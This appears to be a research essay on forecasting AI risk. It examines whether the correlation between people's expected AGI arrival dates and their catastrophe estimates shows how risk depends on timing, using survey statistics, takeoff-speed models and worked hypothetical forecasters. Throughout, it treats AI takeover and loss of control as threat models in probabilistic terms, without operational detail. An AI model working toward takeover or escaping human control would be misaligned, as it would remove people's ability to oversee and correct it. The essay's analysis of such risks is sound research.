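| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The organisers report a correlation of −0.25, on a scale from −1 to +1, between the year attendees expect AGI to arrive and their risk estimates. People who expect AGI later therefore tend to give lower risks. In a straight-line fit, the arrival year accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation). Guessing 34% for every attendee would typically be off by 24.2 percentage points (the standard deviation), and knowing each attendee's arrival year would reduce that only to about 23.4.

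With 59 people, the correlation is also imprecise. The usual method for a confidence interval, Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), turns −0.25 into −0.255, with a standard error of 1/√(59 − 3), or 0.134. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.48 to +0.01. This interval barely includes zero and narrowly excludes −0.50, a correlation twice as strong as −0.25. It also assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. A study would need about 123 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.25 at the usual 5% level.

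A weak correlation can still go with a steep slope. The slope is the correlation times the standard deviation of the risk estimates, divided by the standard deviation of the expected AGI years. The middle half of those years spans only five years, which suggests a standard deviation of about four. The slope is therefore roughly −0.25 × 24.2/4, or 1.5 percentage points less risk for each year later that someone expects AGI. In Lifland's 2022 poll, the median individual's estimate fell by ten points between arrival in 2025–2030 and arrival in the 2030s, or about 1.3 points a year. The two slopes are probably similar by coincidence, since the summit figure could be anything from about zero to three points, and they measure different things.

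### The effect of the 2100 deadline

In the summit survey, differences in the odds of AGI arriving before 2100 should have little arithmetical effect on estimates of risk by 2100, because even the latest of the 59 dates is 55 years before that deadline. The most extreme dates are 2027 and 2045. Suppose an attendee whose 50% year is 2027 gives AGI a 98% chance of arriving before 2100, and one whose 50% year is 2045 gives it an 85% chance. If both put the risk at 36% whenever AGI arrives, they would report risks of 35% and 31%. If the chance of arrival before 2100 fell steadily between those two dates, and dates had no other connection with risk, the correlation between dates and risk estimates would be only about −0.04.

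The deadline matters much more in a sample where many people expect AGI after 2070. In one hypothetical sample, half the respondents expect AGI around 2035 and give it a 95% chance of arriving before 2100, while the other half expect it around 2090 and give it a 55% chance. Everyone's curve is flat, meaning nobody thinks the arrival date affects the danger, and in both halves the conditional risks average 36% with a standard deviation of 24 points. Even so, the early half would report an average risk of 34% and the late half 20%, and the correlation would be −0.36, which is stronger than the summit's.

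Other features of the summit question probably weakened the correlation by adding differences between people's answers that were unrelated to the link between dates and danger. The question covered extinction from any cause, and one attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One would not count a future without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Several said that including physical jobs had made their AGI dates later, by one to three years in one case.

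### Falling curves with a positive correlation

Asha, Boris, Chitra and Dov are hypothetical summit attendees who each lower their risk estimate by one percentage point for every year later that AGI is assumed to arrive. For simplicity, each is certain of one arrival year and thinks any catastrophe would come before 2100. Each therefore answers the summit question with their risk estimate for the arrival year they expect.

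| | Expects AGI in | Risk if 2030 | Risk if 2035 | Risk if 2040 | Risk if 2045 | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2030 | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Boris | 2035 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Chitra | 2040 | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Dov | 2045 | 50% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

Across the four people, the correlation between the year they expect AGI and the risk they report is +0.92. A reader who saw only those two columns might conclude that people think later AGI is more dangerous, but all four think it is less dangerous. If Asha's whole curve were 15 points higher, the correlation would be exactly zero, and all four curves would still fall as the assumed arrival date gets later.

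The reverse is just as easy to construct. In a second group, everyone thinks that each year of delay adds a percentage point of risk:

| | Expects AGI in | Risk if 2030 | Risk if 2035 | Risk if 2040 | Risk if 2045 | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 2030 | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Farid | 2035 | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| Gwen | 2040 | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
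| Hugo | 2045 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

Here the correlation is −0.98, although every curve rises.

Both results come from the same formula. Let T be the year someone expects AGI, a her risk if it arrives in 2030, and b the change in her risk per year of delay, which is the same for everyone in a group. She reports a + b(T − 2030), so the straight line that best fits the group's answers has the slope

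b + cov(a, T)/var(T)

The second term is the slope of the line that relates people's starting risks to their dates. In the first group, b is −1, but starting risks rise by 1.9 points on average for each year later that people expect AGI, so the total is +0.9. In the second group, b is +1 and the second term is −2.9, so the total is −1.9.

The summit survey estimates only the total. A slope of −1.5 points a year could arise if attendees' curves fell by 1.5 points a year and their starting risks were unrelated to when they expect AGI. It could just as easily arise if all their curves were flat and the people who expect AGI later were less worried.

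### What a correlation would need to show

The correlation would be good evidence about risk curves if people's starting risks were unrelated to their dates, but there are several reasons to doubt that. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspects that people often decide how bad the future looks overall and then answer specific questions to match. He got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little faith in current policies were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, though one might have expected them to be more interested in a backup plan.

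In the comments on Heninger's essay, Richard Korzekwa describes a less irrational common cause, the belief that current research leads to AGI by default and with little warning, which makes AGI seem both close and hard to control. Daniel Kokotajlo argues there that dates and risk should be heavily correlated, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare and correct mistakes, and he is surprised that people's views aren't more correlated. But his argument is about the slope of the curve, so even if everyone accepted it, the correlation could still be zero, as it is with the higher curve for Asha.

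Attendees' views on funding are just as hard to interpret. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. The second group may think the problem will largely be solved in the extra years, or they may always have found misalignment less worrying.

To infer from a correlation how respondents' risk estimates change with the assumed arrival date, a researcher would have to define AGI and ask for the risk *given* AGI, without a fixed calendar deadline. Respondents' arrival dates would also have to vary widely and, most importantly, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they think AI is.

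An experiment could come close to meeting that last condition. The researcher would show a random half of the respondents a credible finding that AGI will take longer than they think, then ask everyone for dates and risks. Random assignment would make the two halves about equally pessimistic initially. If the informed half gave dates five years later and risks five percentage points lower than the other half, that would suggest respondents' curves fall by about a point a year. The finding would have to concern only the date, because news that AI research is harder than expected might also persuade people that progress will be gradual and therefore safer, whatever year AGI arrives.

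Surveying the same people twice would also help, because a person's constant pessimism would affect both answers and cancel out of the change between them. This fails if one event, such as the release of an alarming new model, changes both her timeline and her view of the danger. Heninger's proposal to ask about many dangers that have no obvious connection offers another check. If people with short timelines were also unusually pessimistic about pandemics and sea levels, general pessimism would probably explain at least part of the correlation.

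### Objections to the summit sample

When the organisers published the results, one critic objected that they had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of views found around effective altruism and a few of its shared offices. The critic added that the organisers had then put memos by prominent proponents of those views on the reading list, polled the attendees and presented the results as what leaders in the field think. The critic guessed that those views represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

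The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people with such views. They also agreed that some people had answered after reading the agenda and the memos, but doubted that this mattered as much as the critic thought. They had highlighted certain memos only at the start, and soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes. Many attendees had probably thought about the questions long before, and although the organisers lacked full data, they thought it likely that many had answered before reading much.

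Another critic replied that this missed the point about selection, because several other groups also care about existential risk, including Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about half of the five groups the critic listed were decently represented.

The complaint about shared reading concerned memos on how people might use AI to seize power, so it mainly affects the answers about funding. It's hard to see how those memos could have created a link between attendees' AGI dates and their risk estimates. Selection is a bigger problem for the correlation because, as a third commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is far away or not dangerous are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

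This kind of selection can create a correlation among attendees that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of four types of people, who expect AGI either soon or late and see either a high or a low risk, so that dates and risks are uncorrelated. People who expect AGI late and think it safe have little reason to work on AI safety. If all of them stay away from the summit, everyone there who expects AGI late sees a high risk, compared with half of those who expect it soon. Among attendees, the correlation between late arrival and high risk would be +0.5. If something similar happened at the real summit, the negative correlation among everyone who has thought about AI risk may be stronger than −0.25.

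### Other surveys that cover both dates and danger

Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company, surveyed its own staff in April of that year. Their median probability that humans would lose control of AI and suffer extinction or permanent disempowerment was 70%, or 80% when the question included misuse. Most expected AGI in either 2030 or 2035. Conjecture published the risk and date estimates as separate distributions and gave no correlation between them. Only 18 people gave a date, so a correlation of −0.25 among them would have had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to +0.25. The staff had also seen the Metaculus forecast of 2031 before they answered, which probably made their dates more similar.

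The staff expected AGI at about the same time as the summit attendees, but their risk estimate was nearly three times as high. The staff's questions had no end date, which could explain a little of the gap but surely not most of it. Knowing that a group expects AGI in the early 2030s is therefore of very little help in predicting how dangerous its members think it will be.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found strong correlations between their "timelines" and their views on risk. Here "timelines" means when the experts thought people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it sooner tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but this doesn't show how views on risk relate to when experts expect AGI. Field also measured agreement with statements rather than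 asking for probabilities. One statement, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", combines the date and the danger, so someone could reject it either because they think AGI is close or because they think a distant danger still deserves attention.

Two other surveys have similar limits. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half thought the risk of losing control of AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable, but that answer depends on each person's tolerance for risk as well as on how likely they think loss of control is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, 22% of whom said that AGI already exists and so have no future arrival date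 to correlate with a risk estimate.

The largest samples come from AI Impacts, the research group that produced *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Heninger spot-checked the answers to its 2022 survey, comparing each respondent's probability of extinction from loss of control with their probability of human-level AI within ten years. He writes that the two "didn't look correlated" but gives no figure. This doesn't contradict the summit result, because a correlation of −0.25 is hard to see by eye. Heninger was unsure how to interpret the apparent lack of correlation, since respondents might have had detailed models in which timelines and risk are separate, or no model at all.

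Calculating a correlation from these surveys takes care. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the 2023 survey randomly gave respondents different versions of many questions. Some respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by fixed years, while others estimated the years by which that probability would reach fixed levels. Nearly everyone answered a question about extinction, so a researcher could pair timelines with risk estimates, but would have to analyse each version separately.

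As in 2023, the dates also depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The survey's 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2042, but gave the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Combining the answers to both questions would add decades of variation caused only by the wording, which would push any correlation towards zero.

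These researchers' dates are also much more spread out than the summit attendees' dates. One commenter on the summit results, reading from a chart of the 2023 survey, put the middle half of the 50% dates for full automation between about 2045 and some time after 2120. With dates this spread out, the deadline alone could produce a sizeable correlation among people who were asked about extinction within 100 years. The version with no end date would largely avoid this, except among people who doubt that such AI will ever exist.

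Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the 50% date for machines that beat humans at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. This is weak evidence that researchers grew more worried because AGI seemed closer. The mean risk rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their answers. The two surveys also drew separate samples, so the figures don't show whether the researchers whose dates moved were the ones who became more worried.

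## What an assumed arrival date implies about the world

Someone who answers a question about AGI arriving in 2045 has to imagine why it didn't arrive in 2030. Perhaps it was very hard to build, or perhaps governments banned it for a decade. AGI could be much more dangerous in one of these worlds than in the other, even though it arrives in the same year.

### Learning a date and moving a date

Suppose a friend is due for dinner at seven. If you learn that she arrived at nine, you will probably guess that her train broke down and that she was tired and irritable. If you had instead asked her that morning to come at nine, she would have arrived in her usual mood, and you would have had two more hours to cook. Learning that she arrived late gives you evidence about the trains, but asking her to come later has no effect on them.

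Supposing you learn that she came at nine is an evidential supposition, and supposing you move dinner to nine is a causal one. Ernest Adams's *Subjunctive and Indicative Conditionals* (1970) illustrates a closely related difference with the Kennedy assassination. If we learned that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that someone else did, because we know Kennedy was shot. But if we suppose that Oswald had never fired, most of us would conclude that Kennedy would have survived the day.

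David Lewis compared two rules for revising probabilities in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). Conditionalising, which suits evidential supposition, discards every possible world in which the supposition is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they total 100%. Imaging, which suits causal supposition, moves the probability of each world in which the supposition is false to the most similar world in which it is true.

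Bea, an invented forecaster, thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is easy to build and arrives in 2030, and a 20% chance that it is hard to build and arrives in 2045. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if AGI is easy to build, because she expects it to improve very quickly in that case, and at 10% if it is hard. She thinks the arrival date itself does not affect the risk.

| | Bea's view now | If she learns that AGI arrives in 2045 | If something moves the date to 2045 |
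|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| AGI is hard | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 34% | 10% | 34% |

If Bea learns that AGI arrives in 2045, she can rule out the worlds where it was easy to build. If an earthquake disrupts the chip industry and delays AGI until 2045, AGI is still probably easy to build, so her risk estimate stays at 34%. Her risk curve falls from 40% for arrival in 2030 to 10% for arrival in 2045, but she doesn't believe that delaying AGI would make anyone safer.

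### Kokotajlo's late-arrival worlds

Daniel Kokotajlo noticed how much the explanation for a late date matters when he answered Eli Lifland's 2022 poll. His risk estimates for the last two periods, both 50%, were higher than he expected. He had previously said that humanity would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who then expected advanced AI later than he did, were right about when it would arrive. He still thought so, and wrote that with Cotra's timelines his overall risk estimate would be below 50%.

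Assuming that AGI arrives in 2042 doesn't require assuming that Cotra was right. Kokotajlo expected AGI much sooner, so he had to ask what could have delayed it. In some of the worlds he imagined, Cotra had been basically right. Others were "weird", such as one in which a frightening AI accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban that lasts fifteen years, until North Korea builds AGI.

He found it hard to say how dangerous the weird worlds would be, but they felt worse to him than the one Cotra expected. He expected AI to be cheaper to make by then, and he expected more "overhang", meaning computing power that is already available before anyone uses it to build advanced AI. He also expected AI to improve faster once it reached human level.

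### Adding up the kinds of world

A forecaster who reasons like this is averaging over kinds of world. If k stands for a kind of world, the conditional risk for arrival at date t is

r(t) = Σ P(k | t) × r(k, t)

where P(k | t) is the chance of being in that kind of world given the date, and r(k, t) is the risk there if AGI arrives then.

Jonas, another invented forecaster, considers two kinds of world. In one, AI progresses steadily until AGI arrives. In the other, governments halt AI development and someone later resumes it. If AGI arrives in 2030, he assigns all the probability to steady progress, because there is too little time for a long halt.

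| | Weight, 2030 | Risk, 2030 | Weight, 2045 | Risk, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 100% | 35% | 60% | 15% |
| Halted and resumed | 0% | – | 40% | 60% |
| Conditional risk | | 35% | | 33% |

His figure for 2045 is (0.60 × 15%) + (0.40 × 60%), or 33%. His curve is almost flat because two large effects of the date nearly cancel. His risk estimate with steady progress falls from 35% to 15% between the two dates, which alone would lower his overall estimate by 20 points. But the later date also moves 40% of the weight to a much more dangerous kind of world, which adds 18 points back.

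Changing the weights can reverse the direction of the curve. If Jonas put more than 44% of the weight for 2045 on a halt, his curve would rise, even if the risk in each kind of world stayed the same.

Those weights depend on when he originally expected AGI. By Bayes' rule, the weight on each kind of world is proportional to his prior probability for it times the probability that AGI would arrive at that date in such a world. Suppose Vera thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is close and a 20% chance that it needs decades of steady work, while Hal thinks there is a 20% chance that it is close and an 80% chance that it needs decades. Both give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the early 2040s if it needs decades of work, and a 5% chance if it is close, since arriving that late would then take a long halt. They also share Jonas's risk estimates of 15% and 60%.

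| | Vera (short timelines) | Hal (long timelines) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs decades and arrives in the early 2040s | 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% | 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% |
| AGI is close but a halt delays it until then | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% |
| Weight on a halt, given arrival in the early 2040s | 44% | 5% |
| Conditional risk for the early 2040s | 35% | 17% |

Vera and Hal agree about how dangerous AGI would be in each kind of world and disagree only about how close it is. But her estimate of the risk if AGI arrives in the early 2040s is twice his, so a poll would record them as disagreeing about the danger of late AGI.

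The same thing can happen to one person over time. If Hal comes to share Vera's timelines, the late end of his risk curve will rise from 17% to 35%. Kitagawa's formula would count this rise as changed risk, although the change in his timelines caused all of it. Earlier examples, such as Dana's, held the risk curve fixed while the arrival odds changed, which is valid only if the new odds don't alter the forecaster's explanation for each date.

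### What early and late dates suggest

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors call rough, describes worlds in which AI might fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This milestone would probably come somewhat before AGI.

If advanced AI arrives in 2027, Forethought expects the world to be much like it is now. A leading American company builds the system, probably using methods developed from today's. Few industries apart from software have adopted much AI, no binding international agreement covers the technology, and the US government hasn't invested heavily in safety research. AI safety organisations have plenty of money but little time to spend it.

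If advanced AI arrives in 2035, today's leading AI companies may have fallen behind other companies or a government project. Progress may simply have been slower, or current methods may have reached their limits and caused a brief slump in investment. People and institutions will also have had about ten years to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. If advanced AI arrives in 2045, AI will probably have long been part of ordinary economic life, and China is about as likely as the US to be ahead.

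Two of the note's contributors, Mia and Will, gave numerical estimates for some of these differences. A "decisive strategic advantage" means enough power to dominate all rivals.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gains a decisive strategic advantage (Mia) | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| China gains one (Mia) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| US, not China, wins the race to AGI (Will) | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Catastrophe such as war or a pandemic within about a century (Mia) | 3% | 4% | 5% |
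| The same (Will) | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |

The catastrophe rows assume that neither AI nor a tiny group of people has taken control. Both contributors think a later date leaves more time for a great-power war before superhuman AI exists. A war could also cause the delay, for example by destroying chip factories.

Like Kokotajlo, Mia and Will changed their minds once they had filled in the details. They had expected that, if humanity avoided an AI takeover, the future would be better with a later arrival. After making their estimates, both rated a 2035 arrival best. Mia rated 2045 about a third lower than 2027, while Will rated the two almost equally. One reason for the change was that they hadn't fully appreciated how much it matters that China is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage if AGI comes late. They warn that they could have ranked the dates differently on another day.

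Some features of a world where AGI arrives late come from the passage of time. Chips get cheaper, Chinese companies have longer to catch up, and workers learn to use AI, unless whatever caused the delay also interferes with these changes. Other features explain the delay. If AGI didn't arrive until 2045, perhaps today's methods weren't enough, or a ban worked for a while. Delaying AGI by some other means would bring most of the changes that come with time, but it wouldn't make today's methods inadequate.

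The risk from AGI could depend heavily on how it is built. Forethought suggests that current AI may be unusually safe because companies first train it on human writing, which teaches it a lot about human values. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would be harder to train to share human goals. A late arrival date would suggest more dangerous technology if AGI came from a method like that, but not if an earthquake had simply delayed progress.

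### Whether early arrival means a faster takeoff

Forecasters disagree most about what an arrival date implies for "takeoff", the rise from AI that is useful but less capable than humans to AI that far surpasses them. They measure its length between different milestones, so a three-year takeoff in one model isn't equivalent to a three-year takeoff in another.

Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AGI arrives later. If each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, AGI takes longer to reach and improves more slowly afterwards. AI could speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improvements are the fastest to make and probably the easiest to automate, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on them, while a late one would depend more on building factories.

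*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes a mathematical model of part of this argument. The model starts from the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, while better chips and more spending increase the amount available. AGI becomes possible when the amount available reaches the amount needed. As AI takes over some research work, it speeds up both changes.

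Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and take less than a year of preparation. His best guess is that the later system needs 10,000 times as much effective computation, which counts both better algorithms and more computing power. The table shows his odds for the length of takeoff if AGI arrives by 2100, under two assumptions about the median training requirement, measured in basic arithmetic operations.

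| Takeoff lasts less than | Requirement of 10³⁶ operations | Requirement of 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

He used 10³⁶ for his main forecast. The lower requirement would make AGI easier to build, so it would arrive sooner and takeoff would be shorter. An early arrival is therefore evidence of a fast takeoff, as Forethought argues.

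But Davidson also found the opposite relationship when he held the difficulty of AGI fixed. If takeoff is slow, AI that can speed up research appears long before AGI and helps developers get there sooner, whereas in a fast takeoff that help comes late. In his model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years.

Both relationships can hold at once, as in this invented example, which uses his two-for-three trade-off:

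| Difficulty of AGI | Length of takeoff | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 years | 2030 |
| Easy | 1 year | 2033 |
| Hard | 7 years | 2045 |
| Hard | 5 years | 2048 |

Someone unsure how hard AGI is to build would take its arrival in 2030 rather than 2045 as a sign of a faster takeoff. But if they already knew it was easy, they would take arrival in 2030 rather than 2033 as a sign of a slower one. Lifland's poll compared periods decades apart, and few respondents could have been sure how hard AGI was, so Davidson's model mostly supports linking early arrival with fast takeoff in that poll. The model gives much less support for that link when the dates are only a few years apart, such as 2028 and 2031.

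The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) finds a similar link by simulation. It estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will match the best human researchers at "research taste" (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally how quickly AI improves itself. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so METR presents it as a forecast of arrival dates, not takeoff.

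An important ratio in the AI Futures Model is the time each doubling of AI's boost to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took, assuming that only research taste improves. If the ratio is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. With Lifland's median settings, it is 1.2. It is below 1 in 38% of simulations, and in 17% it is no higher than the median forecast of the group's earlier model, which was about 0.7.

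Very aggressive self-improvement occurs in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which a "superhuman coder" arrives in 2027. About two thirds of these early runs still don't have it. Selecting them is an evidential supposition, because it discards every run with a different date and looks at what the remaining ones have in common.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the link. Some settings make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters also built in an assumption that rapid progress in coding tends to go with rapid progress in research taste. This assumption is plausible, but it means the results partly reflect what the forecasters already believed.

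Kokotajlo, one of those designers, isn't sure the link is correct. Part of him thinks takeoff should be extremely fast after a long wait, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then. He also expects the first methods that work to use it inefficiently, which would leave much room for quick improvement. This resembles his 2022 argument about the weird worlds, but it doesn't require a ban.

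Davidson also estimates that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems. But he thinks developers could use it to get more out of systems short of AGI and automate AI research earlier, which might bring AGI forward by about five years. Spare computing power may therefore make a very late arrival less likely, and make takeoff faster if AGI does arrive late. He adds that a late takeoff could be slow if chip technology was approaching its limits and companies had already devoted most of the available chips to AI.

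The disagreement partly depends on why AGI is late. If it is late because every step is hard, the case for a slow takeoff is stronger. Kokotajlo's case for a fast takeoff is stronger if governments halt AI training but let chip production continue. A ban that also covered chip factories would leave a much smaller stockpile of chips.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed how the model estimates when automated coding will arrive. The model originally relied on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and they also consider revenue. These methods estimate how close coding automation is, but the speed of takeoff depends heavily on research taste, which neither method measures directly.

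An assumed arrival date for AGI leaves open how soon superhuman AI will follow. Two people who both suppose AGI in 2030 may be imagining superhuman AI six months later or twenty years later. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* observes that even people who are relatively sceptical of existential risk now often expect AGI within ten years, and suggests that their disagreement with more worried people is probably still mostly about timelines.

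### What respondents in 2022 had to imagine

People who answered Lifland's poll in September 2022 had to guess who would build AGI if it arrived between 2025 and 2030, how they would build it and how governments would have reacted. By late 2026, forecasters had much less to guess, because AGI before 2030 would have to arrive within about three years, probably from existing companies using methods related to their current ones.

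Those methods combine training on human text with reinforcement learning, in which AI practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kokotajlo thinks companies began to expand reinforcement learning greatly in 2024. Forethought notes that the leading projects are in the West, and that many people in the AI safety community work at or with the front-runners. In 2022, Lifland worried that with longer timelines, the leading companies might not care at all about making AI safe. For an arrival before 2030, the leading companies are already mostly known, though their concern for safety may not be enough to make their systems safe.

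The accident and fifteen-year ban that Kokotajlo imagined for 2025 didn't happen. There is still time for an accident or a pause before 2030, but not for a ban of that length.

Forecasters can also observe how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

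For comparison, Davidson guessed in 2023 that AI would make AI research between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast by the time it could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. If he was right, his takeoff period may already have begun or may begin soon. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers only one company and AI may be much more useful for AI research than for other work. Davidson also thought at the time that AGI was unlikely by 2030.

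This acceleration could precede either a slow or a fast takeoff. In Davidson's model, with difficulty held fixed, AI that helps with research well before AGI is a sign of a slow takeoff and an early arrival. In the AI Futures Model, if AI greatly speeds up research before full automation, it tends to do so afterwards too. Forecasters would learn more about takeoff speed from seeing whether the speedup keeps growing as research taste improves.

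Recent forecasts have also changed what a late arrival implies. Christiano was one of the two people whose longer timelines Kokotajlo found reassuring in 2022. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. He wants a pause until AI is much more secure and reliably does what people want. For anyone who agrees with him, AGI arriving in 2045 is much more likely than before to mean that something stopped AI development, rather than that long timelines were right.

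thezvi is less certain about dates. He puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also notes that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen these timelines. If AGI then took until the 2040s, a deliberate slowdown would be one of the first explanations to consider.

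A respondent who has moved from long timelines to short ones since 2022 may therefore give late AGI a higher risk today, as Hal would. A halt could end with a reckless government secretly building AGI, but one that lasted until researchers had solved the main safety problems could make AGI's arrival much safer than steady progress would. Someone who now thinks arrival in 2045 would probably follow such a pause could reasonably give it a lower risk than in 2022.

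### Why the curve doesn't show the effect of slowing down

Suppose AGI is on course to arrive in 2030, and governments are considering an agreement to delay it until 2045. Jonas's risk estimate is 35% for arrival in 2030 and 33% for arrival in 2045, but this small difference doesn't show that the agreement would achieve almost nothing. His 33% is an average over all the ways AGI could arrive in 2045, with a 40% weight on a halt that ended badly. His estimate of the chance that this particular agreement would fail could be different.

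Let h be the chance that the agreement holds and development continues carefully until 2045. Suppose the risk is 15% if it holds, as with steady progress in Jonas's example, and 60% if it collapses and someone resumes development recklessly. The overall risk with the agreement is then

(h × 15%) + ((1 − h) × 60%) = 60% − (h × 45%)

If h is 80%, the risk is 24%, well below the 35% that Jonas expects without an agreement. If h is 40%, the risk is 42%, so the agreement increases it. The agreement reduces risk only if h is above about 56%, and Jonas's curve contains no information about whether h is that high.

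The 15% may also be too optimistic. If steady progress takes until 2045, AGI was probably hard to build, and part of the lower risk may come from a slower takeoff. Under the agreement, AGI would still be as easy to build as it was in 2030, and the extra years would have made computing power cheaper. If the risk were 25% even when the agreement held, h would have to be above about 71% for the agreement to help.

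A steeply falling curve can mislead in the opposite direction. Bea's curve falls from 40% to 10%, but only because she thinks a late arrival would mean that AGI is hard to build. If the governments asked her about the agreement, she would say it wouldn't change the risk.

To estimate the effect of slowing down, a forecaster needs to know how it would happen, including who must take part and what they must stop doing. An agreement that limited only AI training would let chips accumulate for fifteen years, while one that also limited chip production would leave anyone who broke it with far less computing power. Either agreement could delay AGI until 2045, but Kokotajlo's worry about a sudden takeoff applies much more strongly to one that doesn't limit chip production.

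## Reasons forecasters give for falling, flat and rising curves

Eli Lifland explained his own risk curve when he posted his poll in September 2022. His estimate falls from 65% if AGI arrives before 2025 to 45% if it arrives after 2060. He put the chance that humanity avoids an AI catastrophe at about 50%, and divided that 50% among three ways people might solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want.

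| How humanity succeeds | Chance | Effect of a later arrival, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and common-sense precautions are enough | 10% | Little or none, though an early arrival might hurt slightly |
| Researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AI systems but not much from governments | 20% | Probably helps, because researchers have longer to work and the field can grow |
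| Researchers solve it through hard technical work, and coordination slows development while they study AI that is useful but not yet very dangerous | 20% | Perhaps helps slightly |

He was least sure about the third route. If AGI arrives later, there will probably be more "warning shots" (frightening but limited accidents), which might persuade governments to cooperate. But by then the leading companies or countries might not care about alignment at all, which would make cooperation harder. He was also unsure about the second route, because a longer wait for AGI might leave researchers with less time to study powerful systems.

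His curve implies that the chance of success rises from 35% for the earliest arrivals to 55% for the latest. If the easy route contributes 10 points at every date, the other two routes contribute 25 points for the earliest arrivals and 45 for the latest. That would mean he expected extra time to make hard technical work nearly twice as likely to succeed. His risk estimate falls by only 20 points because time hardly affects the easy route and because he thought people would quite often fail even with forty years to prepare.

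The coordination route proved hard to describe in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that he and his co-authors wanted to give their scenario a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too implausible. In the happy ending they published, the leading American company slows down a little and switches to a safer kind of AI. It succeeds, but China is only a few months behind, so the company never has time to be sure that it has. This difficulty supports a high risk estimate for AGI in 2027, when Lifland's third route would have to work within months, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI in 2045.

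### More time for research

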